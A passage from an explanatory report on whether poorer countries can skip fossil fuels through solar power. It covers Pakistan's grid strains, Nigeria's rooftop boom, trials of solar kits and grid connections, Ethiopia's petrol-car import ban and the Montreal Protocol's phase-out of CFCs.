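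The report's best-known figure is that 46% of these countries, with each country weighted by its electricity demand, have overtaken the United States in solar uptake. By a simple count, one third of the 74 countries have done so, according to LifeGate, an Italian news site. The Forum's press release, *Nearly half of climate-vulnerable countries already outpace the US in solar adoption*, leaves out the weighting, which makes the achievement sound more widespread than it is.

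Solar uptake here means solar power's share of electricity, and electricity meets only about 16% of final energy demand in these countries. Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as petrol at the pump or power at the socket. Togo gets 18% of its electricity from solar. If electricity meets the group's average of 16% of final energy demand there, solar provides about 3% of Togo's final energy (0.18 × 0.16). Most of the rest of the group's energy comes from biomass, such as firewood, and from petrol, diesel and gas.

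Walter and colleagues also report that about 51% of the group, again weighted by electricity demand, have overtaken the United States in electrification, the share of energy used as electricity. This can be consistent with an average of 16% because the weighting favours countries that already use a lot of electricity. The data also leave out many of the smaller countries.

Official statistics probably miss much of the solar power. In eight out of ten of the countries, solar panel imports since 2017 total at least three times the capacity governments have recorded. Some panels may be in warehouses or broken, but many are on roofs where officials haven't counted them. Walter and colleagues estimate that the panels these countries imported from China between 2020 and 2025 could generate 218 terawatt-hours a year. They assume that 90% of the panels work and produce a fifth of their maximum output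 on average.

They calculate that this electricity could replace $20 billion a year of imported liquefied gas, or $42 billion of diesel. These are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that every unit of solar power replaces one from a gas plant or a diesel generator, and a panel that gives a village its first electric light replaces neither. The countries in the group that import fossil fuels spent $155 billion on them in 2024.

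There is better evidence that solar power can replace an extension of the grid. In 2019, according to Walter and colleagues, solar panels with batteries were cheaper than a new power line only for places more than 400 kilometres from the grid. By 2026 they were cheaper for places a few tens of kilometres away. Mobile masts similarly saved the cost of running a wire to every house. But somebody still has to repair solar equipment, and many cheap solar products in sub-Saharan Africa have failed within a few years.

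The poorest countries' low use of fossil fuels reflects a lack of modern energy rather than leapfrogging. In low-income countries electricity demand per person has fallen since 2010, and across the 74 countries around 500 million people have no electricity. A family that cooks with firewood has not skipped coal in Goldemberg's sense, because it has no modern alternative. But these countries have built few fossil-fuel plants, so they are freer to choose their energy sources, and Walter and colleagues see this as their opportunity to go directly from biomass to electricity.

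China and India both industrialised largely on coal, which still generates more of their electricity than any other source. Ember's report says that China "went deep into fossil fuels before turning to electricity". China accounted for 58% of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*. But it added those panels to a power system that runs mainly on coal, so it did not skip coal.

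India's renewable output rose by a record 24% in 2025. That year was unusually favourable because mild weather held demand down by an estimated 32 terawatt-hours, and demand grew by only 49 terawatt-hours. Renewables can meet demand growth much more easily in such a year than in one with a heatwave, when people use more air conditioning.

Renewables produced more of the world's electricity than coal in 2025, for the first time in modern history (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026, using Ember's data). But most energy use in poorer countries is not electricity. Many of these countries are skipping some of what rich countries built, such as power lines to remote villages and some new fossil-fuel plants, but none of the figures shows a whole economy that has skipped fossil fuels.

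### Energy and industrialisation

The claim that a poorer country can become rich this way is harder to support, because countries have usually become rich by industrialising, and industry uses a lot of energy. *Industrialization and Energy Demand* (Semieniuk, 2026) examined 16 countries that had grown successfully at some point since the nineteenth century, from the United States and Japan to Vietnam and Botswana. While they were industrialising, their energy use almost always grew faster than their GDP for decades.

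Recent cases mostly follow the same pattern. Between 2003 and 2018, Vietnam's GDP multiplied by 2.2 and its use of modern energy by 3.7. Between 2000 and 2018, Bangladesh's GDP multiplied by 2.9 and its use of modern energy by 3.2. India did somewhat better, since its GDP and its use of modern energy both grew about thirteenfold between 1980 and 2018.

Semieniuk counts only modern energy, which excludes firewood and other traditional fuels. If he had included them, energy use would have grown more slowly than GDP in Bangladesh and only about half as much in India. He has a good reason to exclude them, because an open fire wastes most of its heat. When a family changes from wood to gas, the country's recorded energy use can fall while the family gets more useful heat. Counting wood would therefore hide the growth in the fuels that factories and vehicles need. But the claim that energy intensity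 rises during industrialisation applies only to modern energy, and it can be false for energy as a whole.

Ethiopia and Rwanda look like exceptions even when firewood isn't counted. Ethiopia's economy grew by a factor of 3.6 between 2005 and 2018, while its modern energy use grew by a factor of 3.1. For Rwanda, starting from 2006, the factors were 2.3 and 2.0. But both were still low-income countries in 2025, and Rwanda's manufacturing had grown more slowly than the rest of its economy. They may have found a way to develop with less energy, or they may not have built much industry yet.

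China's energy use grew faster than its GDP between 1952 and 1989, then much more slowly than GDP until 2018, a period that includes some of its fastest growth. So energy intensity can fall for decades while a country is still catching up. But China still depended on coal, and the fall came after a long period of industrialisation that used a lot of energy.

Semieniuk uses this history to criticise the scenarios in the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In the scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C, Africa's GDP per person rises from less than a third of today's world average to near or above that average by 2050. Yet its energy use per person is less than half of today's world average, and in some scenarios does not rise at all. The models assume that poor countries' incomes catch up automatically, without specifying which industries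 will produce the growth. Semieniuk concludes that Africa will either need far more energy than the models allow for or grow much more slowly.

His evidence is about how much energy is used and does not show that the energy has to come from coal or oil. A textile mill can run on solar electricity if the supply is large and steady enough. But a country industrialising this way would need much more than the small panels that light village houses in Goldemberg's example.

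Walter and colleagues believe that poorer countries can now become prosperous with solar power and very little fossil fuel, because solar power is abundant there and now needs no more upfront investment than a fossil-fuel plant. They acknowledge that every economy that industrialised over the past century relied on fossil fuels, and they call electricity necessary for development but not sufficient. Countries may yet prosper this way, but the case so far rests on costs and physical potential, since no country has industrialised that way.

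## What has the solar boom given the people and countries that bought panels?

Solar panels have given cheaper and more reliable electricity to people in poorer countries who could afford the panels and already had machines to run. Very poor households that received a small panel got better light and spent less on kerosene, but researchers have not found that these panels raised incomes. In Pakistan, the best-known case, the boom has also left customers who still depend on the grid paying more of the grid's costs.

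### Pakistan's panels and Pakistan's grid

Pakistan got about 3% of its electricity from solar power at the start of the decade and about 20% in 2025, according to Ember figures reported by the business news site NDTV Profit. Households, farmers and firms bought panels without a large subsidy programme, because grid power was expensive and unreliable. The energy researcher Jan Rosenow reports that the average tariff almost tripled in ten years, and that households in the worst-served districts can go without power for 16 to 24 hours in a day. He puts Pakistan's panel imports since 2020 at more than 51 gigawatts. Over a year, these panels generate roughly as much electricity as a dozen coal plants, although their capacity equals that of about 50, because they produce nothing at night.

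Zaheer Allana, who owns a packaging factory near Karachi, installed solar panels in 2022. They supply about a fifth of the factory's electricity at less than a third of the grid price, which by a rough calculation cuts his electricity bill by at least 13%. He would like to get all his power from solar, but the panels already cover nearly all the usable roof space, so he still buys most of it from the grid.

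When many customers do what Allana did, the grid gets into trouble.

1. A household or factory installs panels and buys less electricity from the grid.
2. The grid's fixed costs hardly change. The power lines still need maintenance, and many Pakistani power stations receive payments for being available whether they run or not.
3. The utilities spread these costs over fewer units of electricity, so the price of each unit has to rise.
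4. Higher prices make panels a better bargain, so more customers install them and sales fall again.

To cover their costs, utilities must charge enough for each unit of electricity to pay for its fuel and a share of the grid's fixed costs. That share grows when they sell fewer units. Customers of Pakistan's distribution companies used almost 12% less electricity in the year to July 2025 than three years earlier. If fixed costs stayed the same, the fixed cost per unit rose by roughly 13%.

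The losses from this "death spiral", as people in the industry call it, may level off. Suppose fixed costs make up 60% of the price of grid electricity, and customers buy 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price. If sales first fall by 10%, the price must rise by about 6%, which loses another 3% of sales. The next round loses about 0.9%, and sales settle roughly 14% below their starting level. If customers instead bought 2% less for each 1% rise, each round of losses would be larger than the one before. Batteries bring Pakistan closer to this second case because they let customers manage without the grid after dark. Pakistan's battery imports from China rose by almost 150% to about $392 million in the first half of 2026, after the war with Iran had disrupted energy supplies.

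For now, many panel owners still rely on the grid after sunset, when demand is highest, so utilities must keep enough power stations ready for the evening while selling much less electricity at noon. Customers without panels help to pay for the stations that sit idle during the day, and many of these customers are too poor to buy panels. Rosenow, who strongly supports solar power, accepts that it can worsen inequality when people adopt it in an electricity system that already works badly.

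The utilities also owe money to power stations that Chinese companies built. Since 2017, China has delivered seven coal-fired plants in Pakistan at a cost of about $9.6 billion. An official told the reporters that overdue payments to Chinese-built plants had passed $1.5 billion by August 2026. The plant at Port Qasim, near Allana's factory, was owed almost $300 million in June. Pakistan's utilities already had a backlog of payments, and falling sales have made it harder to clear. The coal plants also had $3.1 billion of project debt outstanding in 2025, mostly in dollars, which Pakistan has to earn abroad.

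Pakistan therefore built coal plants, bought solar panels a few years later, and is now paying for both, so it did not skip coal. A country that had built fewer power stations would have had less to pay for when its customers turned to solar. Even so, Pakistan has needed its coal plants in 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped almost all shipments of liquefied gas from Qatar, its main supplier, so stations that burn imported coal have been running more again.

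### Nigeria and the African boom

Nigerians who could afford a generator used to run one during power cuts. The grid has partly or completely collapsed at least 222 times since 2010, by Rosenow's count, and about 40% of the population has no electricity, according to Dialogue Earth's *The rise of private solar power in Nigeria*. Petrol was cheap because the government subsidised it. In 2023 a new president, Bola Tinubu, ended the subsidy, and fuel prices jumped 175% overnight, according to Bloomberg's *Nigeria Unplugs From Dirty Generators in Sudden Solar Gamble*. The war with Iran raised fuel prices again in 2026.

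By then, solar panels were cheap enough to compete. More than 200 shops now sell solar equipment in Lagos's Alaba market, West Africa's largest electronics bazaar, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Nigeria, solar panels are the new wedding gift* (2026). One dealer had only a handful of competitors when he opened there in 2008.

Nobody knows how much solar power Nigeria has. The research firm BloombergNEF, which estimates demand for small systems from import data, puts the total at about 6 gigawatts, more than half of it added in 2024 and 2025 (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Solar Boom Bypasses National Grid As Utility-Scale Investment Stalls*). The Africa Solar Industry Association counts about 0.62 gigawatts in operation (Uzoho, 2026, *High Diesel Cost, Unreliable Grid Grow Nigeria’s Industrial Solar by 32%*). The association has probably missed many household systems, and some of the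 imported panels may not be in use.

The same gap appears across the continent. Africa imported about 26 gigawatts of solar equipment in 2025 but reported installing only about 10, according to International Energy Agency figures in allAfrica's *Africa's Solar Boom Shifts From Mega-Projects to Small-Scale Systems*. Some panels may be unused or uncounted, and the agency suggests that traders may have re-exported some of the equipment. About 15% of the imports are cells rather than finished panels, and African factories may be making some of these into panels.

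Analysts who track Chinese exports expect Africa to add 17 gigawatts of solar in 2026. They expect 36 countries to install record amounts, and 19 of those to more than double the previous year's additions. According to WAMC's radio report on their work, *An underground solar boom* (2026), this would more than cover the average yearly growth in the continent's electricity demand. The forecast relies on customs data, so it could be too high if many panels stay in storage.

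The panels' output is also easy to exaggerate. The Los Angeles Times reports that small-scale solar power in Nigeria "comfortably exceeded what the grid delivers" by the end of 2025. But this seems to compare the panels' maximum output in full sun with what the grid actually supplies. If panels average a fifth of their maximum output, as Ember assumes in its estimates, 6 gigawatts of them would supply an average of about 1.2 gigawatts over the year, which may well be less than the grid provides.

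### Paying for a system, and keeping the generator

A solar system that can run a three-person Nigerian home costs $4,500, according to BloombergNEF's research. That is about seven times the price of a new petrol generator, but the generator then costs roughly $200 a month in fuel. BloombergNEF also found that the solar system can pay for itself in as little as 16 months. At $200 a month, the savings would take about 19 months to cover the difference in price, so the 16-month figure presumably applies to households that use more fuel or pay more for it.

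Either way, the investment looks excellent for someone with $4,500. A family that has to borrow would pay interest of about 27% to 36% a year. A two-year loan at 30% would cost about $250 a month, more than the family had spent on petrol. The family would save money only after repaying the loan, and most Nigerian households can't wait that long or borrow that much. People therefore paid cash for most of the $8.5 billion of small-scale solar equipment sold in sub-Saharan Africa in 2025.

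People with less cash can start small. One mother at Alaba wanted only enough equipment to run lights and a fan for her daughter at university, and thought she might add a television later. Some companies let customers pay in instalments as they use the system. A programme backed by the World Bank aims to bring new or better electricity to 17.5 million Nigerians through home systems and small local grids, and to retire more than 280,000 diesel generators.

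Many Nigerian households keep their generators when they buy panels, a practice known as fuel stacking. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes this to the cost of a full solar system. A family might run its lights and fans on solar power and start the generator for the refrigerator, or after several cloudy days. It spends less on petrol but has to maintain both systems. This is sensible for the household, but it means Nigerians are often adding solar power to their generators instead of replacing them.

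Countries that import fuel also save foreign currency when their people use less of it. Sri Lanka imports all its oil and gas, and in some months its government has spent up to 30% of its foreign exchange reserves on fossil fuels. The country has to import panels too, but a panel keeps producing electricity for years after it has been paid for. The government wants renewables to supply more than 70% of electricity by 2030. To reach that target, it needs investors to pay for five major transmission lines and more battery storage.

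### Better light or higher income?

Nigerians who buy panels were often already running refrigerators and televisions on petrol generators, so they can save money at once. A family that has never had electricity has no petrol bill to cut and may gain only a lamp. Researchers have tested how much a lamp helps in randomised trials, in which they choose by lot who gets one and compare those people with the rest.

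For *A First Step up the Energy Ladder?* (2016), Grimm, Munyehirwe and colleagues gave small solar kits to 150 of 300 households in 15 remote Rwandan communities. The kit cost about $30 and had a 1-watt panel, a lamp, a radio and a phone charger. Most households were subsistence farmers, who spent an average of 45 cents a day in cash per person. Six months later, nearly everyone who still had the kit was using the lamp, but few managed to charge a phone with the kit.

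Households that received a kit used more than twice as much light, counting both brightness and hours. They spent almost 70% less on kerosene, and their total spending on energy other than cooking fuel fell by 557 Rwandan francs a month, or about 92 US cents. Forty-five percent of them thought the air at home had improved, compared with 3% of the other households, but they did not report better health. More children studied after dark. Boys of primary school age studied 13 minutes longer a day, while girls of the same age mostly moved their studying from the afternoon to the evening.

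The kits did not noticeably change how long people worked for money. Heads of household with a kit worked about 21 minutes more a day, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.215). Grimm and colleagues had not expected much change, because almost everyone farmed and there was little other work. They calculated that a kit pays for itself in 18 months. That is correct for the smallest version, a lamp and panel costing $16.50, but with savings of 92 cents a month, the full $30 kit would take almost three years, which is about as long as it lasts.

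The Rwandan households got their kits free, but villagers in India had to pay for the service studied in *Does basic energy access generate socioeconomic benefits?* (Aklin, Bayer and colleagues, 2017). The researchers surveyed 1,281 households three times between 2014 and 2015, in 81 small settlements without grid power in Uttar Pradesh. In settlements picked at random, the company Mera Gao Power offered to build a solar microgrid if at least ten households signed up. For 100 rupees a month, about $1.67, a subscriber got two LED lights and a phone charger for five hours a day. Only one household in seven accepted, and the company built microgrids in 21 settlements.

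Because many settlements turned the offer down, the researchers estimated two effects. The first compares all the settlements that received the offer with those that did not, and shows that the offer reduced monthly spending on black-market kerosene by 14 rupees. The second is the effect in settlements that actually got a microgrid, which is the first effect divided by how much the offer raised the chance of getting one. The offer raised that chance by 0.29, so spending in those settlements fell by 14/0.29, or about 48 rupees, close to the published estimates of 47 to 49 rupees. The share of households with electricity there rose by 29 to 36 percentage points.

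Subscribers saved only about half as much on kerosene as they paid for the subscription, so they probably spent more on energy in total. Aklin and colleagues found no consistent effect on savings, household spending, new businesses, women's working hours or studying by electric light. They regard the last three results as fairly precise zeros, which is true for the effect of being offered a microgrid but less so for the effect of having one. The estimated effect of having a microgrid on studying was a fall of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 10, so the data are also consistent with a rise of 15 points. The trial also lasted only a year, in a state where the government subsidised kerosene, and subscribers might save more on kerosene where people pay full price.

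*Small Off-Grid Solar Systems Displace Kerosene*, a review of such trials by the same researchers (Aklin, Bayer and colleagues, 2017), similarly found that small solar systems reliably reduce spending on kerosene, but found only weak evidence of wider social or economic benefits. Extra study time may not help much either. In a Ugandan trial that Grimm and colleagues describe, children with solar lamps studied more but their test scores fell, perhaps because the lamps flickered.

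In IndiaSpend's *Basic Energy Access Does Not Unlock Broader Socio-Economic Benefits*, Michaël Aklin said the main problem was "not the number of hours but the amount of power available". A system that powers two lamps and a phone charger can't run a sewing machine or a mill. If too little power were the whole explanation, connecting people to the national grid, which can run both machines, should have done much more for their incomes.

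Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, tested this in western Kenya. They studied 2,289 unconnected households near transformers in 150 rural communities. In half of the communities, households paid the normal price of $398 for a connection. In the other half, households received time-limited offers.

| Price of a connection | Communities | Increase in the share of households connecting |
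|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25 | 95 percentage points |
| $171 | 25 | 23 percentage points |
| $284 | 25 | 6 percentage points |

Each connection cost an average of $1,226 to build. The researchers surveyed connected households roughly 16 and 32 months after connection. By the second survey, these households used only about 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, enough to run a 60-watt bulb for six hours a day. The researchers found no meaningful change in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. On an index combining the economic results, the effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. People did say they were more satisfied with their lives, though some may have been trying to please the interviewer.

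Demand was low partly because households lacked cash. When the researchers asked about a connection at $171, 58% of households said they would accept it, but only 27% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. But being unable to pay for a connection doesn't explain the lack of economic benefits, because the comparison includes people who got their connections free. Those people could still have lacked the money for appliances, and the supply was unreliable.

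Earlier studies found large benefits from grid electricity in several countries, including South Africa and the Philippines. Lee and colleagues point out that most of these studies did not assign connections at random, and that better-off households tend to get electricity first. In the Kenyan communities they studied, households that already had a connection owned more land and lived in better houses. But 32 months may also be too short for a family to buy machinery and build up a business, or for children who study more to get better jobs.

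The Kenyan trial suggests that more power would not have been enough to raise incomes in the Indian villages. To earn money from electricity, a household also needs equipment to run and customers for what it makes. Allana already had both when he bought his panels, so cheaper power reduced his costs immediately. The trials don't contradict the reports from Karachi and Lagos, because the people in the trials were much poorer. The trials also provided power to homes, so they don't show what happens when electricity brings a factory to a district. But they do make it hard to argue that solar lamps in villages will make a poor country prosperous.

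### How Thurber grades solar power

Mark Thurber's memo for Energy for Growth Hub grades different uses of solar power by the three tests he drew from mobile phones.

| Use of solar power | Thurber's assessment in 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms supplying a grid | Successful | The grid needs other sources when there is too little sun |
| Panels on homes and businesses | Partially successful | Users can't draw as much power as they want at any time |
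| Solar mini-grids | Not yet proven | Few have covered their costs |

Solar farms do best because they only have to produce cheap electricity in bulk for the grid to deliver. In Kenya, wind and solar farms make up more than 20% of generating capacity, a much larger share than rich countries had at a similar stage. But the grid still has to match supply to demand after sunset. Rich countries usually do this with gas-fired stations, which are expensive in a country without gas pipelines. California increasingly uses batteries, but Thurber warns that it also has plenty of conventional power stations in reserve. Nigeria has little investment in solar farms, so its boom is almost entirely in the rooftop systems that Thurber grades lower.

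A rooftop system falls short of a good grid because the household is limited by the equipment it has bought. The inverter, which converts current from the panels for ordinary appliances, limits how much power the household can use at once. A one-kilowatt inverter can't run a two-kilowatt kettle, even at noon. The battery limits how much energy the household can store, so after a few cloudy days the lights may go out early in the evening.

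The owner can buy a bigger system, but most of the extra capacity will be idle most of the time. A grid avoids much of this waste by sharing capacity among customers. Suppose ten homes each need two kilowatts at some point in the day. With separate systems, they need equipment for 20 kilowatts. If no more than four need the power at the same moment, a shared supply of eight kilowatts is enough. A national grid does this for millions of customers and can also bring in power from places where the sun is shining or a river is full.

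Mini-grids, which serve a village or a small town, offer some of the same advantage. But they have few customers, so one mill starting up can be a large part of the demand, and fewer people share the fixed costs. Thurber thinks mini-grids may turn out to be a stopgap for remote places until they can become part of a larger grid. Nigeria has more mini-grids than any other African country, with about 132 megawatts of solar capacity, or 31% of the continent's mini-grid total, according to the industry association.

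Rosenow applies the same three tests and concludes that solar power passes all of them. He and Thurber disagree mainly because they compare it with different things. Thurber compares it with a modern grid that supplies power whenever the customer wants it, and adds that even a diesel generator is more flexible than panels with a battery. Rosenow compares it with the grids that Pakistanis and Nigerians actually have. For a household that loses power for 16 hours a day, panels and a battery may well be an improvement, much as M-Pesa was for a villager with no bank nearby.

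Owners' behavior tends to support Thurber. Many Pakistanis with panels still buy from the grid at night, and many Nigerians keep their generators. Batteries are narrowing the difference, though. Storage in Africa cost an average of $112 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from $144 two years earlier, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Emerges Africa's 2nd Largest Solar Energy Importer, Ahead of Egypt*. At that price, a family using five kilowatt-hours a night could store one night's supply for about $560. Storing three nights' supply, to cover cloudy days, would cost nearly $1,700, more than twice the price of a petrol generator.

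## What happens when a law, and not a better product, closes off the older technology?

Nigerians who bought solar panels could keep their petrol generators for cloudy days. A ban removes that kind of fallback. Ethiopia has banned imports of petrol and diesel cars since 2024, and under the Montreal Protocol every member of the United Nations has agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both laws worked best where a good substitute was already on sale or nearly ready for sale. Where there was no such substitute, governments often had to allow some use of the older technology.

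### What Ethiopia banned

In January 2024, Ethiopia announced the world's first ban of this kind, which took effect immediately. The transport minister, Alemu Sime, told a parliamentary committee that Ethiopia produces no fuel and spends a lot of foreign currency importing it, according to the Australian motoring site CarExpert. People who already owned petrol cars could keep driving them.

The government has since widened the ban.

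- **2024.** It first stopped imports of fully built cars. It then told embassies and international organisations that they too could import only electric vehicles, as The EastAfrican's *Ethiopia bans diplomatic missions from importing fossil fuel cars* reports.
- **Mid-2025.** It banned the kits from which Ethiopian firms had been assembling petrol cars, three-wheelers and motorcycles. CleanTechnica's *Ethiopia Updates ICE Vehicle Import Ban* (2025) says that hybrid cars and ambulances were exempt.
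- **October 2025.** The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, extended the ban to diesel trucks.

Ethiopia's main motive was financial. Estimates of its annual spending on fuel imports range from about $4 billion to more than $5 billion, and petrol subsidies had cost the state billions over a decade. In 2023 the government defaulted on its bonds. The next year, the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend it $3.4 billion on terms that included floating the currency. The birr then fell by about 30% against the dollar, making imported fuel even more expensive.

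Electricity, by contrast, was cheap and produced locally. About 96% of it comes from hydropower. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, which Ethiopia completed in 2025 for about $5 billion, can produce 5,150 megawatts, and the country has power to spare for its neighbours. A unit costs about 10 US cents to deliver, roughly half the price in nearby countries, according to *EV sales boom in Ethiopia* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Bareo Hassen Bareo, a state minister for transport, told Bloomberg that Ethiopia can produce electricity locally and set the price itself.

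Abiy announced the truck ban while opening a plant that liquefies Ethiopian natural gas. He offered duty-free imports to buyers of gas-powered trucks, said about 2,000 buses would switch to gas, and on the same visit laid the foundation stone of an oil refinery, allAfrica reports. The refinery is to process Ethiopian crude. Ethiopia is trying to stop importing fuel, but it seems willing to burn its own fossil fuels.

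### Electric cars since the ban

Ethiopia's government counted 7,000 electric vehicles in the country in 2022 and more than 100,000 in 2025. Their share of all vehicles on the road rose from under 1% to nearly 6%, compared with a world average of 4%. In Addis Ababa, the capital, more than 60% of newly registered cars in 2024 were electric.

Nobody has independently verified these counts, as Gulf News' *Ethiopia’s EV bet* points out. The total number of vehicles is also uncertain. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Ev Adoption Gains Pace After Gas Car Import Ban* (2026) puts it at 1.7 million, which fits the 6% figure, but *Ethiopia goes electric following gas car ban* (Kuebler and Wegayehu, 2026) puts it at 1.2 million, which would make the share about 8%.

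A further doubt is that the Ethiopian government's count of electric vehicles may be too high. Arab Times' *Fuel shortages and high prices push adoption of EVs in Africa* (2026) reports that China exported 19,386 electric vehicles to the whole of Africa in 2024 and 44,358 in 2025. That makes 63,744 over two years, but the government's count implies that Ethiopia alone added about 93,000 between 2022 and 2025. The rest may have arrived in 2023, through other countries, or as kits. The government may also be counting motorcycles and three-wheelers. Even so, electric cars have clearly become common in Addis Ababa.

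It is also hard to tell how much of the growth the ban caused, because the government cut taxes on electric cars as well. The news agency APAnews lists the taxes on petrol and diesel cars as an excise of up to 100%, 15% value added tax, a 10% surtax and a 3% withholding tax. Electric cars are exempt from the first three. The customs duty on them is 15% if they arrive fully built, 5% if partly assembled and zero if Ethiopian workers assemble them from a complete kit. On a car worth $10,000 at the border, the buyer of a fully built electric model would pay $1,500 in duty, while excise alone could add $10,000 to the price of a petrol one. That difference might have persuaded many people to buy electric cars even without a ban.

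### Price, charging and repairs

A BYD Seagull, a small Chinese hatchback, sells in Addis Ababa for 3.6 million birr, or about $23,000. That is less than some second-hand petrol saloons cost before the ban, and banks lend more readily for a new electric car than they did for an old petrol one. But the average Ethiopian earns about $1,000 a year, and only 13 people in 1,000 have a car. So the ban affects most Ethiopians mainly through buses, taxis and the cost of moving goods.

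Taxi drivers who can raise the money for an electric car have done well. Abdurahman Ali told Kuebler and Wegayehu that he used to spend 40,000 to 50,000 birr a month on petrol and now spends at most 5,000 on electricity, charging at home. If he saved 35,000 to 45,000 birr a month, he would recover the full price of a Seagull in about seven to nine years. The purchase makes more financial sense for a driver who needs a new car anyway. Bethelhem Eshetie had given up her taxi because petrol and spare parts cost too much, and six months later she returned to work with a new electric car.

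Other owners have had more trouble. Awgachew Seleshi, a civil servant who bought an electric car in 2024, complained of power cuts, expensive Chinese spare parts, a shortage of mechanics and poor resale value (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). He bought early, and repairs may have become easier since. Petrol supplies are unreliable too. Deghareg Bekele, an architect, used to queue for two or three hours to fill his tank. Four months after buying an electric Volkswagen, he told Harter (2025, *Powering up*) that he was pleased with it.

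Ethiopia started with almost no public charging. By 2026 it had around 200 public charging stations according to Gulf News, or around 500 according to Kuebler and Wegayehu, perhaps because some people count chargers and others count sites. Most are in the capital. On 31 October 2026 the state electricity company opened 11 fast-charging stations in six cities, bringing its own network to 14 stations with room for about 150 vehicles at once. Most owners charge at home, which the roughly 45% of Ethiopians without electricity can't do.

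The gap is widest in the countryside, where charging hardly exists. An aid worker quoted in an article on the news site Ethiopanorama said electric vehicles were "simply not viable" for taking aid there. His agency could keep using the vehicles it had, but it could not import new petrol or diesel cars to replace them.

The ban has probably done little so far to reduce Ethiopia's fuel bill. If 100,000 electric vehicles had each replaced a taxi that burned 50,000 birr of petrol a month, the petrol saved would be worth about $370 million a year at pump prices and the mid-2026 exchange rate. That is less than a tenth of what the country spends on imported fuel, and the true saving is likely to be smaller because most private cars burn much less than a taxi.

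Lorries still need diesel. When the war with Iran disrupted supplies in 2026, Ethiopia halved its daily diesel supply for two months and drivers queued for weeks, allAfrica reports. A country that had replaced its diesel lorries would have escaped much of this, but Ethiopia had stopped importing them only a few months earlier, and those already on its roads will last for years.

Ethiopia also hoped the ban would create an industry. Gulf News reports that the government had licensed 17 companies but that only one, BKG Manufacturing, had begun work when Bloomberg visited, though other accounts commonly describe 17 assembly plants. BKG builds about one electric minibus a day from parts that a Chinese company designs and makes.

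### How firm the ban is in 2026

The ban was still in force in late October 2026, but the government has made exceptions and is planning to replace it. In October 2024 the Finance Ministry agreed to admit some petrol and diesel cars stuck at the port of Djibouti and the inland port of Dire Dawa, once their owners had paid customs taxes, according to Addis News (2024). allAfrica reports that in June 2026 the central bank allowed embassies, foreign investors and international organisations to import fuel for their own use if they paid with their own foreign currency. An embassy may therefore be able to import petrol for the cars it already has, even if it can't import another petrol car.

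Accounts differ on how Ethiopia enforces its ban on petrol and diesel cars. *Electric Vehicle Import Mandate and ICE Vehicle Ban* (2024), an entry in the Climate Change Laws of the World database, describes very high import duties on these cars. Ethiopia's trade officials describe a prohibition, which they expect to have to lift.

Their reason is the World Trade Organization, which Ethiopia has been trying to join since 2003. Its rules generally forbid members from banning imports but allow them to tax imports. In April 2026 the trade minister, Kassahun Gofe, told the countries negotiating Ethiopia's entry that the government meant to replace the car ban with a customs duty before joining. One of his negotiators, Tages Mulugeta, added that taxes or environmental rules would still discourage people from buying petrol cars (Endale, 2026, *Ethiopia to Reconsider Auto Import Ban as Part of WTO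 Accession Efforts*).

By November 2026 a new government had taken office and Ethiopia had signed 11 of the 17 trade deals it needs, according to the WTO (2026). If the new ministers keep to the plan, Ethiopia will end up with a heavy tax on petrol cars. Rich people and businesses that need a petrol car could then buy one by paying the tax.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled most of the world's refrigerators, propelled the contents of its spray cans and cleaned its circuit boards. Sunlight breaks them apart high in the atmosphere, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, the gas that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs.

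The fairly modest first version of the treaty required rich countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s. "Consumption" meant production plus imports minus exports, so the limits applied only to new supplies, and a family could keep its old refrigerator. The treaty also required the parties to review the limits at least every four years in light of new evidence. In 1990 they agreed to end CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to the start of 1996.

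In 1987, substitutes for CFCs were ready for only some uses. Spray-can makers in the United States had already changed to other propellants because their government had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Refrigeration was harder. Chemists had a good candidate in HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, but nobody was yet making it commercially or had finished testing its safety. Factories began to produce it in quantity in the early 1990s. Governments therefore passed the law before the main substitute for refrigerators was on the market, although they first required only a 50% cut and moved to a full ban as substitutes appeared.

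#### More time and more money for poorer countries

Article 5 of the treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. They could increase their use in the meantime, up to that limit. Under the final timetable, they froze their consumption of CFCs in 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and ended it in 2010, 14 years after the rich countries. Factories in rich countries could keep making limited amounts of CFCs for them after 1996.

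China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, despite the extra time it allowed. Both expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator, and rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. They joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Countries outside the treaty also had a commercial reason to join, because members could not trade the controlled chemicals with them.

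The fund pays what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment, and would have spent $300,000 of that anyway to replace worn-out machines. The fund would pay the remaining $700,000. Rich countries provide the money but share control of it. The committee that approves projects has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If it has to vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group.

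The parties set a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other developing countries joined. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the largest sum so far.

#### Exemptions

Some people still needed CFCs after the deadline. In 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that a use could be exempt if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and if no acceptable and affordable substitute existed. A government had to apply for a specific quantity, and the parties decided whether to allow it.

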